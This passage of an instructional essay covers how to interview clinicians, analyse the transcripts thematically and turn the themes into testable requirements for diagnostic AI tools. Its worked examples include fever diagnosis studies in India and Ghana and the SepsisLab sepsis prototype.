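Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments suggested that participants did know what had influenced them. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and how they are asked. People can say what they are attending to at that moment, and doing so need not change how they solve the problem. Asking them to explain themselves does change it, because they have to think about something extra. Long after the event, they have to reconstruct what they were thinking.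 When psychologists later compared reports given during a task with those given afterwards, the later reports contained substantial forgetting or invention in every task.

On this account, thinking aloud is the more trustworthy technique, and the interviewer should say "tell me what you're thinking" rather than "tell me why". On a ward, though, a doctor may not want to say "this could be cancer" in front of the patient. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* combined thinking aloud with later interviews. Doctors in training thought aloud during real consultations, then used the transcripts to explain their reasons in an interview. They still had to reconstruct those reasons, but with a record of their own words in front of them.

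The objection applies more strongly to the critical decision method because the method relies on memory. Its questions about events get more reliable answers than its questions about causes. A doctor can usually remember which test she ordered, and the hospital record can confirm it, but nothing can confirm why she thought of ordering it.

A related difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Klein and MacGregor found that cues were hardest to obtain for the rapid decisions typical of experts, because recognition made the cues less accessible to consciousness. An interviewer who questions patiently can recover some of them. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how neonatal intensive care nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis (NEC), a dangerous bowel disease. Nearly every early sign of NEC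 also appears at some point in infants without it. Experienced nurses followed several small changes over time and looked for clusters, a skill that the teaching literature did little to convey. A tool that used only the latest set of observations could not do this.

Hindsight is a further problem with recalled cases, because people who know how something ended tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A doctor whose patient turned out to have scrub typhus may remember suspecting it on the first evening, although her notes from that evening say "viral fever". Klein and MacGregor thought that memory for critical incidents was good even after a year, and pointed out that people had thought about and discussed them in the meantime. Discussion helps people remember an incident, but it also gives them time to improve the story. The timeline helps because the doctor has to say what she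 knew on each day, and the notes help more. Interviewers can also ask about a case that was never diagnosed, so that knowing the answer can't affect the doctor's account.

### A sample guide for a fever patient seen on day three

Ginsberg and colleagues warn that an interview guide has to follow from the research question, or the team will collect unfocused data. Suppose the question is how doctors at a district hospital choose a treatment for fever before antibody tests become useful. The guide below would take about 45 minutes. It follows the critical decision method, but asks about the most recent unclear case instead of the most memorable one.

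| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Think of the last patient you saw around the third day of a fever whose diagnosis wasn't clear. What happened, from the moment you got involved?" | To get a real, recent case in the doctor's own words, without interruption |
| "Let's put that in order. Which day of the illness was it, which results did you have, and which were you waiting for?" | To separate what the doctor knew on day three from what arrived later |
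| "Before any results came back, what did you think it might be?" | To get the first list of possibilities, which records often leave out |
| "What had you noticed about the patient by then, and what had the family told you?" | To collect cues without asking for a theory of why they mattered |
| "Did you change your mind at any point? What had just happened?" | To find the findings that shifted the diagnosis |
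| "What did you start that day, and what did you hold back? What else could you reasonably have done?" | To examine a decision point and its alternatives |
| "What might a newly qualified doctor have missed?" | To bring out knowledge that the doctor takes for granted |
| "Suppose he had worked in an office and not in a paddy field. What would you have done differently?" | To check whether a cue that the doctor mentioned would have changed anything |
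| "What did you most want to know that evening and couldn't find out? Would it have changed the treatment?" | To find a gap that a tool might fill, and to discard information that is merely interesting |

The question about the day of illness comes early because the answer changes what the other answers mean. A physician in the Indian study pointed out that the platelet count in dengue may be normal for the first two or three days and drop suddenly around the fifth. A normal count on day three therefore does little to rule out dengue, and a doctor who says "the platelets were fine" may have been reassured too soon.

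The doctor should tell the story from memory first and open the notes at the second question, if the hospital's rules allow it. Differences between the doctor's account and the notes are worth discussing, as long as the interviewer doesn't treat them as mistakes. It also helps to test the interview guide beforehand. Chitrapady and colleagues had five experts review theirs, tested it on two physicians, and then made small changes.

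### Questions about AI

The guide has no question about AI yet. Many interviewers would add one such as "Would you want the tool to explain how it reached its suggestion?" A typical reply would be "Yes, it should be transparent."

The question already contained the answer, "transparent", so the doctor could easily agree. That answer also fits very different designs, such as a ranked list of findings, a set of similar past patients, or a table of how often the tool is wrong. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the pathologist and the general physician asked for quite different things, but they would have appeared to agree if the interviewers had stopped at "transparent".

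A better question is about the patient the doctor has just described: "It's the evening of day three, and you have the blood count. A screen shows scrub typhus at 40% and dengue at 35%. What do you do next?" The doctor might reply that she would search the skin again for an eschar, and start doxycycline, the usual antibiotic for scrub typhus, if she couldn't find another explanation by morning. The interviewer can then ask what would make her ignore the screen. If she asks for more information on it, the interviewer can say that there is room for only three items and ask which one she would remove, so that she can't say yes to everything.

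Her answers are still predictions about a situation she hasn't been in. But they include an action, a time and a reason for doubt, and a team can test each of these with other doctors to see whether those doctors behave as she expected.

Direct questions about a tool are more useful when they concern work that the clinician already does. In the Indian interviews, one physician discussing the difficulty of introducing AI asked of a stand-alone app, "who is going to populate this app?", and added that nobody has time. He could raise this problem because he knew who enters data at his hospital, even if he knew little about AI.

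## Turning transcripts into themes

A half-hour interview produces about 4,500 words of transcript, so ten are as long as a short book. That is too much to design software from directly, so the team has to reduce it to a few pages of themes. Researchers who say they used "thematic analysis" may have done this in quite different ways, because they disagree about what a theme is.

### Three families of thematic analysis

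Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, sort the methods into three families: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive.

Researchers who use a coding reliability approach assume that a passage has a meaning that any careful reader should recognise. They write a codebook early, with a definition for each code, instructions for spotting it, exclusions and examples. Several people then apply the codebook independently, and the team calculates how often they agreed. These researchers see their own opinions as a source of bias, which the procedure is meant to keep out.

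Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, instead treats researchers' backgrounds as useful, because they develop the themes by interpreting the data. A nurse who has worked on a fever ward will notice things in a transcript that an engineer will miss. The researcher has no fixed codebook, and she renames, splits and merges codes as she understands the interviews better. One person can do the whole analysis. The word "reflexive" refers to the researcher's duty to examine how her own position shapes her reading. On this account, themes can be stronger or weaker but not correct or incorrect, and the interviews have to support them.

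Codebook approaches fall between the two. They use a structured codebook to chart the analysis and divide the work, but not to measure accuracy. The best known, framework analysis, came from social policy research, where teams that often included beginners had to answer specific questions by a deadline.

| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a theme is | A topic, chosen early | Usually a topic, chosen early | An interpretation, developed from the codes |
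| Codes | Fixed before the main coding | Structured, but open to change | Open throughout |
| Why use several coders | To measure agreement | To divide the work | To challenge one another's readings |
| The researcher's viewpoint | A bias to control | Part of the analysis | A resource to examine and use |

Braun and Clarke advocate the reflexive approach and consider the coding reliability approach limited. They also argue that researchers can't coherently mix the two, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

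A developer should choose the method that suits the question. Two people looking for the findings doctors use to tell dengue from scrub typhus ought to produce nearly the same list from the same transcript, and a codebook is a sensible way to get it. Explaining why doctors give antibiotics to patients who turn out to have dengue requires interpretation. A team can use the same transcripts for both questions if it treats them as two analyses and reports which one produced each result.

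### Six phases, from a remark to a theme

Braun and Clarke's six phases (2006) are easiest to follow when applied to real remarks. The remarks below come from Chitrapady and colleagues' interviews with Indian physicians. The codes and theme are illustrative, not the ones the researchers reported.

In the first phase, familiarisation, the researcher reads every transcript several times and makes notes. She might notice how often the physicians count days.

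In the second phase she codes each passage that bears on the question.

| Remark | Code |
|---|---|
| "All serology become positive after about a week only" (on scrub typhus) | Antibody result too late to guide treatment |
| "missed the diagnosis in the first week unless we have a strong suspicion" (on leptospirosis) | Suspicion stands in for the test |
| "none of the other tests are kind of conclusive" (on typhoid, apart from the slow culture) | Reliable test slow, quick tests unreliable |
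| "which area they come from" (on narrowing the possibilities) | Home district used as evidence |

The codes are more informative than "serology" or "geography" would be. A one-word label records only the physician's topic, so the researcher would have to go back to the transcript to find out what he said about it.

In the third phase she groups the codes into possible themes. It works better to group them by what the remarks have in common than by subject. Sorting by subject would put the three remarks about tests under "tests" and the one about districts under "epidemiology", and would miss that in all four the physician has to act before the laboratory can help, and uses something else instead. A possible theme is therefore "test results arrive after the decision". Braun and Clarke originally called this phase "searching for themes" and later renamed it "generating initial themes", because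 the old name suggested that the themes already existed.

In the fourth phase she checks the theme against the coded passages and then against all the interviews. This theme needs correcting. The physician who complained about typhoid tests also said that dengue does not usually pose that problem, and a rapid antigen test can detect dengue early. The physicians complained about late or unreliable results mostly for leptospirosis, scrub typhus and typhoid. These are also the fevers that need antibiotics, because all three are bacterial.

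The fifth phase is defining and naming each theme. This one could now be "For the bacterial fevers, the result comes after the decision", with a sentence or two on what it covers and what it leaves out, such as dengue. It is narrower than the first version and much more useful to a designer, because it shows where a tool's probability estimate could change the treatment.

The sixth phase is writing, which often exposes weak themes. If the researcher can't explain a theme in a few paragraphs with supporting quotations, she has to return to an earlier phase. The phases overlap in practice, and most analysts go back at least once.

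### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Another researcher might have focused on the "strong suspicion" in the same remarks and developed a theme about experience, in which senior physicians manage without the test and junior ones don't. Whether such differences in interpretation are a problem depends on the type of thematic analysis.

In coding reliability approaches, disagreement between coders is a problem. Researchers usually assess agreement with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce, for example when two researchers each decide whether the code "result came too late" applies to the same 50 passages.

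| | B applies the code | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the code | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A does not | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 15 + 25 = 40 passages, so the observed agreement is 40/50 = 0.80. Some of that would happen even if both were guessing. Each applies the code to 40% of passages, so by chance they would both apply it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both withhold it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which makes 0.52 in total. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

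κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though its cut-offs are arbitrary.

Kappa can be low for a rare code even when the coders almost always agree. Suppose two coders read 50 passages. Both apply a code to one passage, each applies it to two more that the other leaves out, and neither applies it to the remaining 45. They agree on 92% of passages, but they would agree on 88.7% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. A rare code can be important, for example if it marks a danger that one physician in ten has noticed, so a team should look at the passages behind a low kappa before dropping the code.

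Kappa fits coding reliability because the codebook is fixed, the coders work separately, and the team believes that each passage has a right answer. In reflexive analysis, the codes change during the work, often only one person is coding, and a second reader who sees something else adds an interpretation without proving the first one wrong. Aiming for a high kappa also favors broad, descriptive codes, which Braun and Clarke point out are easier to agree on. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a physician mentioned a blood test, but less often on whether he was relying on his suspicion in place of one.

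A reflexive analyst could see whatever she wanted to see in the transcripts, and calculating kappa wouldn't remove that risk, because two people trained on the same codebook can make the same mistake. It helps more if the analyst shows how she got from passage to code to theme, reports the passages that don't fit, and asks a colleague to argue for other readings.

### Themes and topic summaries

Braun and Clarke illustrate the difference between a topic summary and a theme with a student's survey that asked people with pernicious anaemia, an autoimmune disease that stops the body absorbing vitamin B12, about their experiences with general practitioners (GPs). "Experiences with GPs", divided into positive and negative, would have been a topic summary, and the student could have written that heading before anyone replied. One of the themes, "GP lottery", covered the unpredictability of support,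 including the anxiety of patients who had a good GP and feared losing that doctor to a move or retirement. Filing those replies under "positive experiences" would have hidden the anxiety.

Researchers often present topic summaries as reflexive thematic analysis. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) reviewed 20 papers from one journal and found some mismatch between methods and assumptions in every one. Topic summaries were common, usually with a subtheme for each kind of barrier or experience and no overall point. Most papers contained no discussion of theory. Some researchers worried about bias, stopped collecting data at saturation or asked participants to validate the findings, all of which presuppose that an analysis can be accurate or inaccurate.

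Braun and Clarke found similar results in 31 papers in *Health Promotion International*. In 22 of the papers, the 2006 article was the only work of theirs cited, and the procedures varied so much that they suspected some researchers had not read it. Some papers had 20 to 30 themes and subthemes, which left room for only a sentence or two on each. They thought framework analysis would have suited several of the studies better, because the researchers knew in advance what information they needed.

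Braun and Clarke judged other people's work by the standards of a method they invented. They took the first papers that the journals' search pages returned, and included any that cited them, whether or not the researchers claimed to follow their approach. They didn't name the weak papers, to avoid shaming anyone, so readers can't check the verdicts. The reviews are good evidence that readers can learn little about what a team did from the label "thematic analysis". They are weaker evidence that the findings were wrong, since a team can produce a usable list of barriers under the wrong label.

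The checklists that journals ask researchers to complete are part of the trouble. The two most common are COREQ, which has 32 items for interviews and focus groups, and SRQR, which covers qualitative research in general. Both include saturation, so a researcher doing reflexive analysis may feel obliged to claim it. Braun and Clarke wrote an alternative, the Reflexive Thematic Analysis Reporting Guidelines (RTARG). They reviewed COREQ and SRQR item by item, kept or reworked the items that suited reflexive analysis, rejected the rest, and added a list of practices to avoid.

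They want researchers to state their theoretical assumptions, reflect on their own role, and describe what they did instead of reciting the six phases. They call RTARG "guidelines" because not every item will apply to every study, and they warn that following the guidelines mechanically won't improve anything. Later the same year, Braun and Clarke's *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research* (2024) extended the idea to all research that shares these assumptions, whatever the method of analysis.

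A developer reading a report that follows RTARG can expect to learn who did the analysis and what background and assumptions they brought to it, but shouldn't expect a kappa or a claim of saturation. For a study of a diagnostic tool, that background should include whether the analysts were also building the tool, since people tend to find a need for what they are making.

### Ten physicians in India

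The Indian fever study shows that a topic summary can still be quite useful. Chitrapady and colleagues recruited ten physicians between July 2024 and April 2025, and a doctoral student interviewed them. Two researchers annotated the transcripts independently, settled their differences by discussion, and had a subject expert check the result. They then coded the transcripts, grouped the codes, and reviewed the themes with subject experts two or three times.

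The researchers reported four themes: clinical experience and practice, diagnosis and challenges, parameters in diagnosis, and AI in clinical practice. These are nearly the same as the headings in the interview guide, so the researchers had chosen their themes before the first interview. One subtheme covers why the physicians specialised in infectious diseases, which has no bearing on a diagnostic tool.

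The researchers also call their analysis reflexive, but they stopped at saturation, worked towards consensus and asked experts to validate the themes, which are respectable practices in other kinds of analysis. Calling the work framework analysis, which it closely resembles, would remove most of the inconsistency without changing the findings.

The physicians named the clues they rely on before any test can help, and a developer can turn these almost directly into a list of inputs for the tool.

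| Input | What the physicians said about it |
|---|---|
| Where the patient lives or has been | Dry cattle country suggests scrub typhus; forest, the tick-borne Kyasanur Forest disease; waterlogged farmland, leptospirosis; the coast, malaria |
| Season | Leptospirosis comes with the monsoon, and dengue peaks after it |
| White cell count | Low in dengue; normal or raised in scrub typhus and leptospirosis |
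| Skin and eyes | An eschar suggests scrub typhus; a rash that pales under pressure, dengue; bleeding in the white of the eye, leptospirosis |
| Pattern of the fever | Chills, then high fever, then sweating suggest malaria |
| Day of illness | Decides which tests can be positive and what a normal result means |

The last row comes from a subtheme that does contain a claim. The physicians insisted that a tool must account for time, because symptoms and test results change from week to week.

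Sorting by topic, though, puts physicians who disagree into the same paragraph. For scrub typhus, the researchers report a peak from August to October and also a rise from December to April, while one physician said he saw little seasonality. All of them are probably right about their own districts. A developer who took "season" from the list and applied it the same way everywhere would build in an error. Similarly, one physician had little trouble with dengue, while another put it among the hardest fevers to diagnose because its symptoms overlap with those of Kyasanur Forest disease. The second physician evidently treats patients from forest areas, and the difficulty of diagnosing dengue depends on which other diseases are present locally.

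The analysis also misses a theme that connects two of its subthemes. In one, the physicians say that new symptoms appearing in hospital may go unrecorded. In the next, they say that the fevers become easier to tell apart as the illness develops. Together, these points mean that hospital records tend to omit the changes that would settle the diagnosis, which matters a great deal to anyone training a model on those records.

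### Twenty-six health workers in Ghana

Bawah, Abdulai and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Cognitive and Contextual Challenges in Febrile Illness Diagnosis*, did look for connections. They also used reflexive thematic analysis, and interviewed 26 healthcare professionals in Ghana about diagnosing fever to learn why health workers seldom keep using the decision-support systems and bedside tests they are given.

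They found difficulties in health workers' reasoning and in their circumstances. Health workers had to decide under uncertainty, used rules of thumb, and were prone to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. The circumstantial difficulties were that tests were unavailable or patients couldn't afford them, health workers and patients had trouble communicating, and patients' records were scattered.

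Their main finding is that these difficulties interact and accumulate from one stage of diagnosis to the next, which reinforces empirical treatment (treatment without a confirmed diagnosis). For example, a patient who can't pay for a test might receive malaria drugs because malaria is common. If the clinic then writes "malaria" in its notes, the next health worker may have no reason to reconsider, and the error may never be discovered, even though each step was understandable.

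This changes where the tool should intervene, because a tool that only ranks diagnoses at the first visit would leave most of that chain unchanged. Bawah and colleagues argue for systems that fit the workflow and support reasoning under these constraints, and criticise tools that concentrate on tests or on enforcing guidelines. A tool might, for example, suggest the cheapest test likely to change the treatment, or check on the third day whether the fever has responded.

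The Ghanaian study has limits. "Premature closure" is a standard term in the literature on diagnostic error, so the analysts were interpreting the interviews using an existing theory. People rarely notice their own premature closure, and interviews alone can't show how often it happened or how many patients it harmed. That would require comparing first diagnoses with later test results.

Both studies are useful. A developer can use the Indian list to decide which fields to put on the screen, and the Ghanaian analysis to understand why some of them will stay empty and what happens next. With only the Ghanaian themes, a developer would still have to ask someone about eschars and white cells. Some of the difference between the studies may also come from their samples. The Indian interviewees were all specialists, several of them in hospitals with good laboratories, and perhaps they had less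 reason to talk about patients who couldn't pay.

### The same interviews, analysed twice

Comparing the two fever studies can't show how much the themes depend on the analyst, because the interviewees, countries and questions were all different. Two Dutch papers allow a better comparison. The November 2026 paper *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* reanalyzes the 16 interviews that Mingels and colleagues reported in March.

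The original analysis examined what clinicians need to know about an AI tool. Mingels coded the interviews without a prior framework and built a codebook. Two colleagues independently applied it to four of the 16 interviews, and the three discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The resulting themes covered what a good information sheet should contain, such as which patients' data the developers used to train the model.

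Mingels and Hannah Piehl, one of those two colleagues, did the reanalysis with a partly different team. They coded the transcripts against the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, then regrouped the material into five themes. They interpreted these themes using concepts from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. They now asked how clinicians decide what counts as useful knowledge and who takes responsibility when a tool is wrong.

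One theme was what the researchers call tinkering. Clinicians who had received no training tried different inputs to see how the output changed. One said that for a fit 80-year-old he would enter the age as 70 to see how a more vital patient would respond to treatment. Another theme was responsibility. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a tool themselves and relied on developers, review boards and regulators to have done so, but the clinicians remained accountable for the decision. The researchers also criticised their own earlier assumption that better information would lead to proper use, since trust also depends on institutions and habits.

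The first analysis would lead a developer to write a clearer information sheet, while the second might lead her to add a mode for trying out "what if" inputs, kept separate from the patient's record so that a false age never gets into it. The second analysis doesn't show that the first was wrong, and the same clinicians may well want both changes.

This is evidence that results depend on the question and the theory. It is weaker evidence that they depend on who does the analysis, because Mingels and Piehl coded the interviews both times. Testing that would require giving the same transcripts and question to teams that had no contact with each other. The original interview guide also limited what a reanalysis could find. Its questions covered information but not power or responsibility, so the researchers had only what the clinicians had volunteered on those subjects.

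With little effort, a team can have two people with different jobs, such as a developer and a nurse, each draft themes from the same three transcripts before comparing them. If the drafts differ, the team should explore both interpretations in the remaining interviews.

### Software and language models

Researchers have long used software to store transcripts, mark passages with codes and retrieve all the passages with a given code. The Indian and Dutch teams both used one such program, ATLAS.ti, but people did the coding. Braun and Clarke suspect that even this kind of software encourages researchers to create too many codes, and that working by hand encourages too few.

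An earlier attempt to automate part of the reading used word counts. Worthington, Christie and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Unmet Needs in Major Depressive Disorder*, wanted a method quick enough for companies that develop digital health tools. They interviewed ten American psychiatrists for an hour each and used a program to find word pairs that at least six of them had used. It found six, including "side effect", "family history" and "make sure". The program then extracted the sentences around each pair, which cut the text to 21% of its original length. Two researchers read these extracts and sorted them into 14 categories and four themes. One finding was that psychiatrists choose antidepressants partly for their side effects, to counteract a patient's symptoms.

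The method's weakness is what it may miss in the other 79%. Worthington and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose remarks that only one person made and can obscure disagreement. They didn't analyse the full transcripts for comparison, so nobody knows what was lost. In the Indian interviews, a threshold of six in ten would probably have removed one physician's question about who was going to enter the data, and another's observation that chikungunya, a viral fever, now sometimes discolours the tip of the nose.

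Language models have made that filter unnecessary, because a model can read every sentence. A current model can code ten transcripts against a codebook in minutes and attach the supporting passage to each code. It can also propose its own codes. *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) compares human codes with a generative model's codes for the same material on life and healthcare in Ghana and the UK. The model's codes were much like those of an average human coder, and its interpretations were more general and abstract.

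A designer needs specific codes. In one row of that comparison, the label "Support System Difference" stands beside "Lack of communal support in the UK". The first is a topic, and only the second shows what the difference was. Both people and models can produce topic labels, and a team that uses a model should ask it for codes that state a claim and reject those that don't.

Opinion on using a model to code transcripts divides along the same lines as the three families. A team that believes passages have correct codes can treat the model as another coder and test it as it would a person. For example, it could code four of its ten transcripts by hand, have the model code them with the same codebook, calculate kappa for each code, and read the passages where the two differ. It shouldn't run the model twice and count the agreement as a check, since both runs would share the same errors. It should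 also search the transcripts for each quotation the model returns, in case the model has altered or invented one. Because clinicians describe real patients, the team needs to check beforehand whether the interviewees' consent and the hospital's rules allow it to send the transcripts to an outside company.

In 2025, Braun and Clarke joined Tanisha Jowsey and other researchers in an open letter that rejected generative AI for reflexive analysis. They argued that interpretation is a human activity that a model can only imitate, and they objected to the technology's environmental and social harms. Even developers who don't accept all of these arguments face a practical problem. The people who will write the requirements have to know the interviews well, and reading a model's summary won't give them that knowledge.

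A model can still help researchers by looking for evidence against a theme they have drafted themselves. A researcher who had written "test results arrive after the decision" could ask for every passage in which a physician had a reliable result in time. In the Indian transcripts, that search should have found the passages about dengue.

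## Turning themes into requirements that can be checked

A theme describes a problem but doesn't specify what to build. If test results arrive after the decision, a developer could build a tool that estimates probabilities without the test, one that suggests a faster test, or one that reminds the doctor to look at the result when it comes. Many studies go straight from their themes to a design, or to advice such as "the system should be transparent". Readers then can't tell why the team chose that response, and nobody can check whether the finished software does what was intended.

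### From a remark to an acceptance test

A team can avoid this by keeping a written record that links each requirement back to the theme, code and remark it came from, and forward to the test that will show whether the software meets it. The table works through two remarks, one from a fever physician interviewed by Chitrapady and colleagues and one from an emergency physician in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. The other entries are illustrations.

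| Step | Fever | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | "after one week again, the picture is going to change" | "If it triggers after two or three hours, I already know that" |
| Code | Same finding means different things on different days | Alert comes after treatment has started |
| Theme | Nobody can interpret a fever patient's results without the day of illness | The warning comes after the decision |
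| Requirement | R1. The tool must take in the date the fever began and display the day of illness beside its list of diagnoses | R2. The tool must show no sepsis alert once a clinician has recorded suspected sepsis or ordered antibiotics for it |
| Acceptance test | Enter 30 invented patients with known onset dates. The screen must show the right day for all 30 | Replay the records of 200 past emergency patients in the order staff entered them. No alert may appear after the diagnosis or the order |

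Writing the test exposes gaps in R1. It doesn't specify whether the day the fever began is day 0 or day 1, and two programmers could reasonably choose differently. R1 is also too weak, because software could display "day 3" correctly without using it to rank the diagnoses. The physician's point was that the day changes what the findings mean. So the team also needs a requirement, R3, that a negative antibody test for leptospirosis must lower the estimated probability of that disease less on day 3 than on day 10. A tester can check this by entering the same patient twice and changing only the date.

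R2 is flawed in a different way, because software that never raises an alert would meet it. R2 must be paired with R4, which requires the tool to estimate the risk of sepsis within ten minutes of the first vital signs, even with no laboratory results.

A team can follow the chain from themes to requirements to find themes that led to no requirement, and write down why. It can also trace requirements back to find any that rest on no remark. These may be good requirements, since they can come from the law or from medical research, but the team should know that no clinician asked for them. If a developer wants to drop the onset date because it slows down data entry, the team can look up who raised it and ask them.

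Showing the requirements to the people interviewed also helps. For *Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025) observed discussions of 143 patients at a Beijing cancer hospital, interviewed 17 clinicians and drafted a framework of functions. They then asked the interviewees whether the framework fully represented their views. This check can confirm only that the team understood the clinicians.

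### Six clinicians and the Epic sepsis score

The sepsis remark comes from a study that went from interviews to a working prototype. Many hospitals use record software from the American company Epic, which includes a sepsis module that calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The researchers asked the six clinicians to recall a recent sepsis patient and describe how they had used the module, which all of them had come to ignore.

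The clinicians' first complaint was that the module was late. The emergency physician said that following it would put her department three to four hours behind. The module needs vital signs and laboratory results, and few of these are in the computer when a patient arrives. Sometimes it raised an alert shortly after a doctor had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics, and hospital policy still required staff to respond.

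The clinicians also found the alerts inaccurate. The same physician said that emergency physicians already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so she ignored the false alarms.

Four of the six found the score hard to interpret, and the clinicians couldn't see why an obvious case sometimes scored lower than a less obvious one. The module listed how much each factor contributed, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. The requirement "The tool must explain its score" would have been useless, because the module already met it.

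Five clinicians said the score didn't tell them what to do next. The researchers attributed this to the module being aimed at the wrong stage of diagnosis. They divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The module helps only with the decision, which clinicians regard as their own, and some felt it was competing with them. One clinician doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but said a simple prompt to consider sepsis would be worth acting on. Another wanted to know which tests to order, and when.

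The researchers drew five design strategies from these interviews and built a prototype called SepsisLab. The last column of the table adds an example requirement for each strategy.

| Complaint | Design strategy | In the prototype | A requirement one could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and inaccurate | Predict future risk | Forecast of the risk over the next four hours | R4, above |
| Unexplained | Make explanations easy to find | Bar chart of the tests that would most reduce uncertainty | The three findings that raised the score most appear on the first screen, without a click |
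| No next step | Suggest actions | Five missing tests, with a preview of how each might change the forecast | The list never includes a test that staff have already ordered |
| None | Show uncertainty | Shaded band around the forecast | Once the missing results arrive, the new score falls inside the band for at least 90% of patients |
| Wrong stage | Support the steps before the decision | All of the above | A clinician can record a diagnosis without first answering the tool |

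The clinicians wanted to know why a patient's score was high, but the bar chart shows which missing tests would make the forecast more certain. That information is reasonable to display, but it doesn't explain the score.

The other break is that the uncertainty strategy isn't based on any complaint. The researchers had a good reason to add it, since sepsis is an uncertain diagnosis and a single number hides that. Their choice of display is harder to defend. They chose a shaded band partly because earlier research had found that people trust such bands, although they knew that other displays lead to more accurate judgements of risk. They reasoned that clinicians only needed to compare risks, not read exact values. Still, a team aiming for appropriate reliance should choose the display that leads to the most accurate judgements, even if people trust another one more.

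### How SepsisLab decides which test to suggest

The forecast comes from a neural network that reads the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory values in time order. It produces p, the probability that sepsis will begin within four hours. The program then decides whether to suggest more tests by calculating the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how far it is from certainty:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

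The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, e = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.69 for p = 0.5, the least certain prediction possible, and e = 0.09 + 0.23 = 0.32 for p = 0.9. With base 2, the values are 1 and 0.47. The program suggests tests whenever e is above 0.25, so it suggests them even for a 90% prediction. With natural logarithms, it suggests none only when p is above about 93% or below about 7%.

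Entropy depends only on p, so it doesn't show whether another test would help, or which one. One patient may have a 50% risk because no blood results are back, and another because the results are all back but conflict. More tests would help the first patient far more than the second.

The program therefore uses a second measure to rank the tests. It assumes that each missing value follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, draws many sets of plausible values, and runs the network on each set. The standard deviation of the resulting predictions, U, measures how much the missing results matter. If the predictions are all near 50%, U is small and the tests would hardly change the forecast.

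To judge a single test, such as lactate, the program draws 500 possible results for it. For each one, it redraws the other missing values and recalculates the standard deviation. The average of these standard deviations, Uᵢ, is the expected uncertainty once the lactate result is known. The program puts the test with the largest expected fall in uncertainty, U − Uᵢ, at the top of the list. If U is 0.20 and Uᵢ is 0.11 for lactate and 0.16 for a white cell count, the expected falls are 0.09 and 0.04, so lactate comes first.

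A formula that ranks tests only by how much they would help the model leaves out how long a result takes, what the test costs and whether the answer would change the treatment. Blood cultures take at least eight hours, so a culture could rank highly even if its result would come too late. A team could require, for example, that the tool suggest only tests whose results usually arrive within an hour.

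The researchers tested the method on stored records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.79 when they deleted every laboratory result to imitate a patient who has just arrived, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all the results.

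A few well-chosen tests recovered nearly all of the lost performance. But intensive-care patients are sicker than most people who walk into an emergency department, and the algorithm could select only results that doctors had ordered.

The same six clinicians then tried the prototype for about half an hour each, thinking aloud as they reviewed ten stored patient records, five from patients with sepsis. All six liked the forecast and the suggested tests. One physician said of the suggestions, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". He meant this as praise, but a doctor who orders whatever a program suggests is relying on it too much. Others worried about the model's reliability and about seeing too much information at once. Two spoke of seeing the risk eight or ten hours ahead, but the model predicts only four hours ahead, so the team still has to decide how early a forecast must come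 to be useful.

The researchers did not measure diagnoses, so the study shows that the clinicians liked the design but not that it would help them recognise sepsis sooner or more often. The same clinicians' complaints had shaped the prototype, and one of the questions was "How do you like the design?"

Several members of the team published a second paper in 2024, *SepsisLab: Early Sepsis Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification and Active Sensing*, which refined the algorithm and extended the tests on stored records to Amsterdam and Ohio. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* said they already start treatment at the first suspicion of sepsis. If clinicians do this, a forecast is most useful for patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, and a trial should count those patients separately.

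### Why a demand for accuracy is not yet a requirement

Clinicians often ask for accuracy and sometimes give a figure. The Indian fever physicians wanted a tool with sensitivity and specificity above 90–95%, because they thought that doctors and existing tests already reach 80–90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. These figures can be checked, but a tool can reach them and still be wrong half the time it names a disease.

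Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive with fever and 10% of them have scrub typhus. A tool with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 patients. With 90% specificity it also flags 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. Of the 180 patients flagged, only half have scrub typhus. In general, the share of positive results that are right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

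where prevalence is the share of patients tested who have the disease. It has a large effect.

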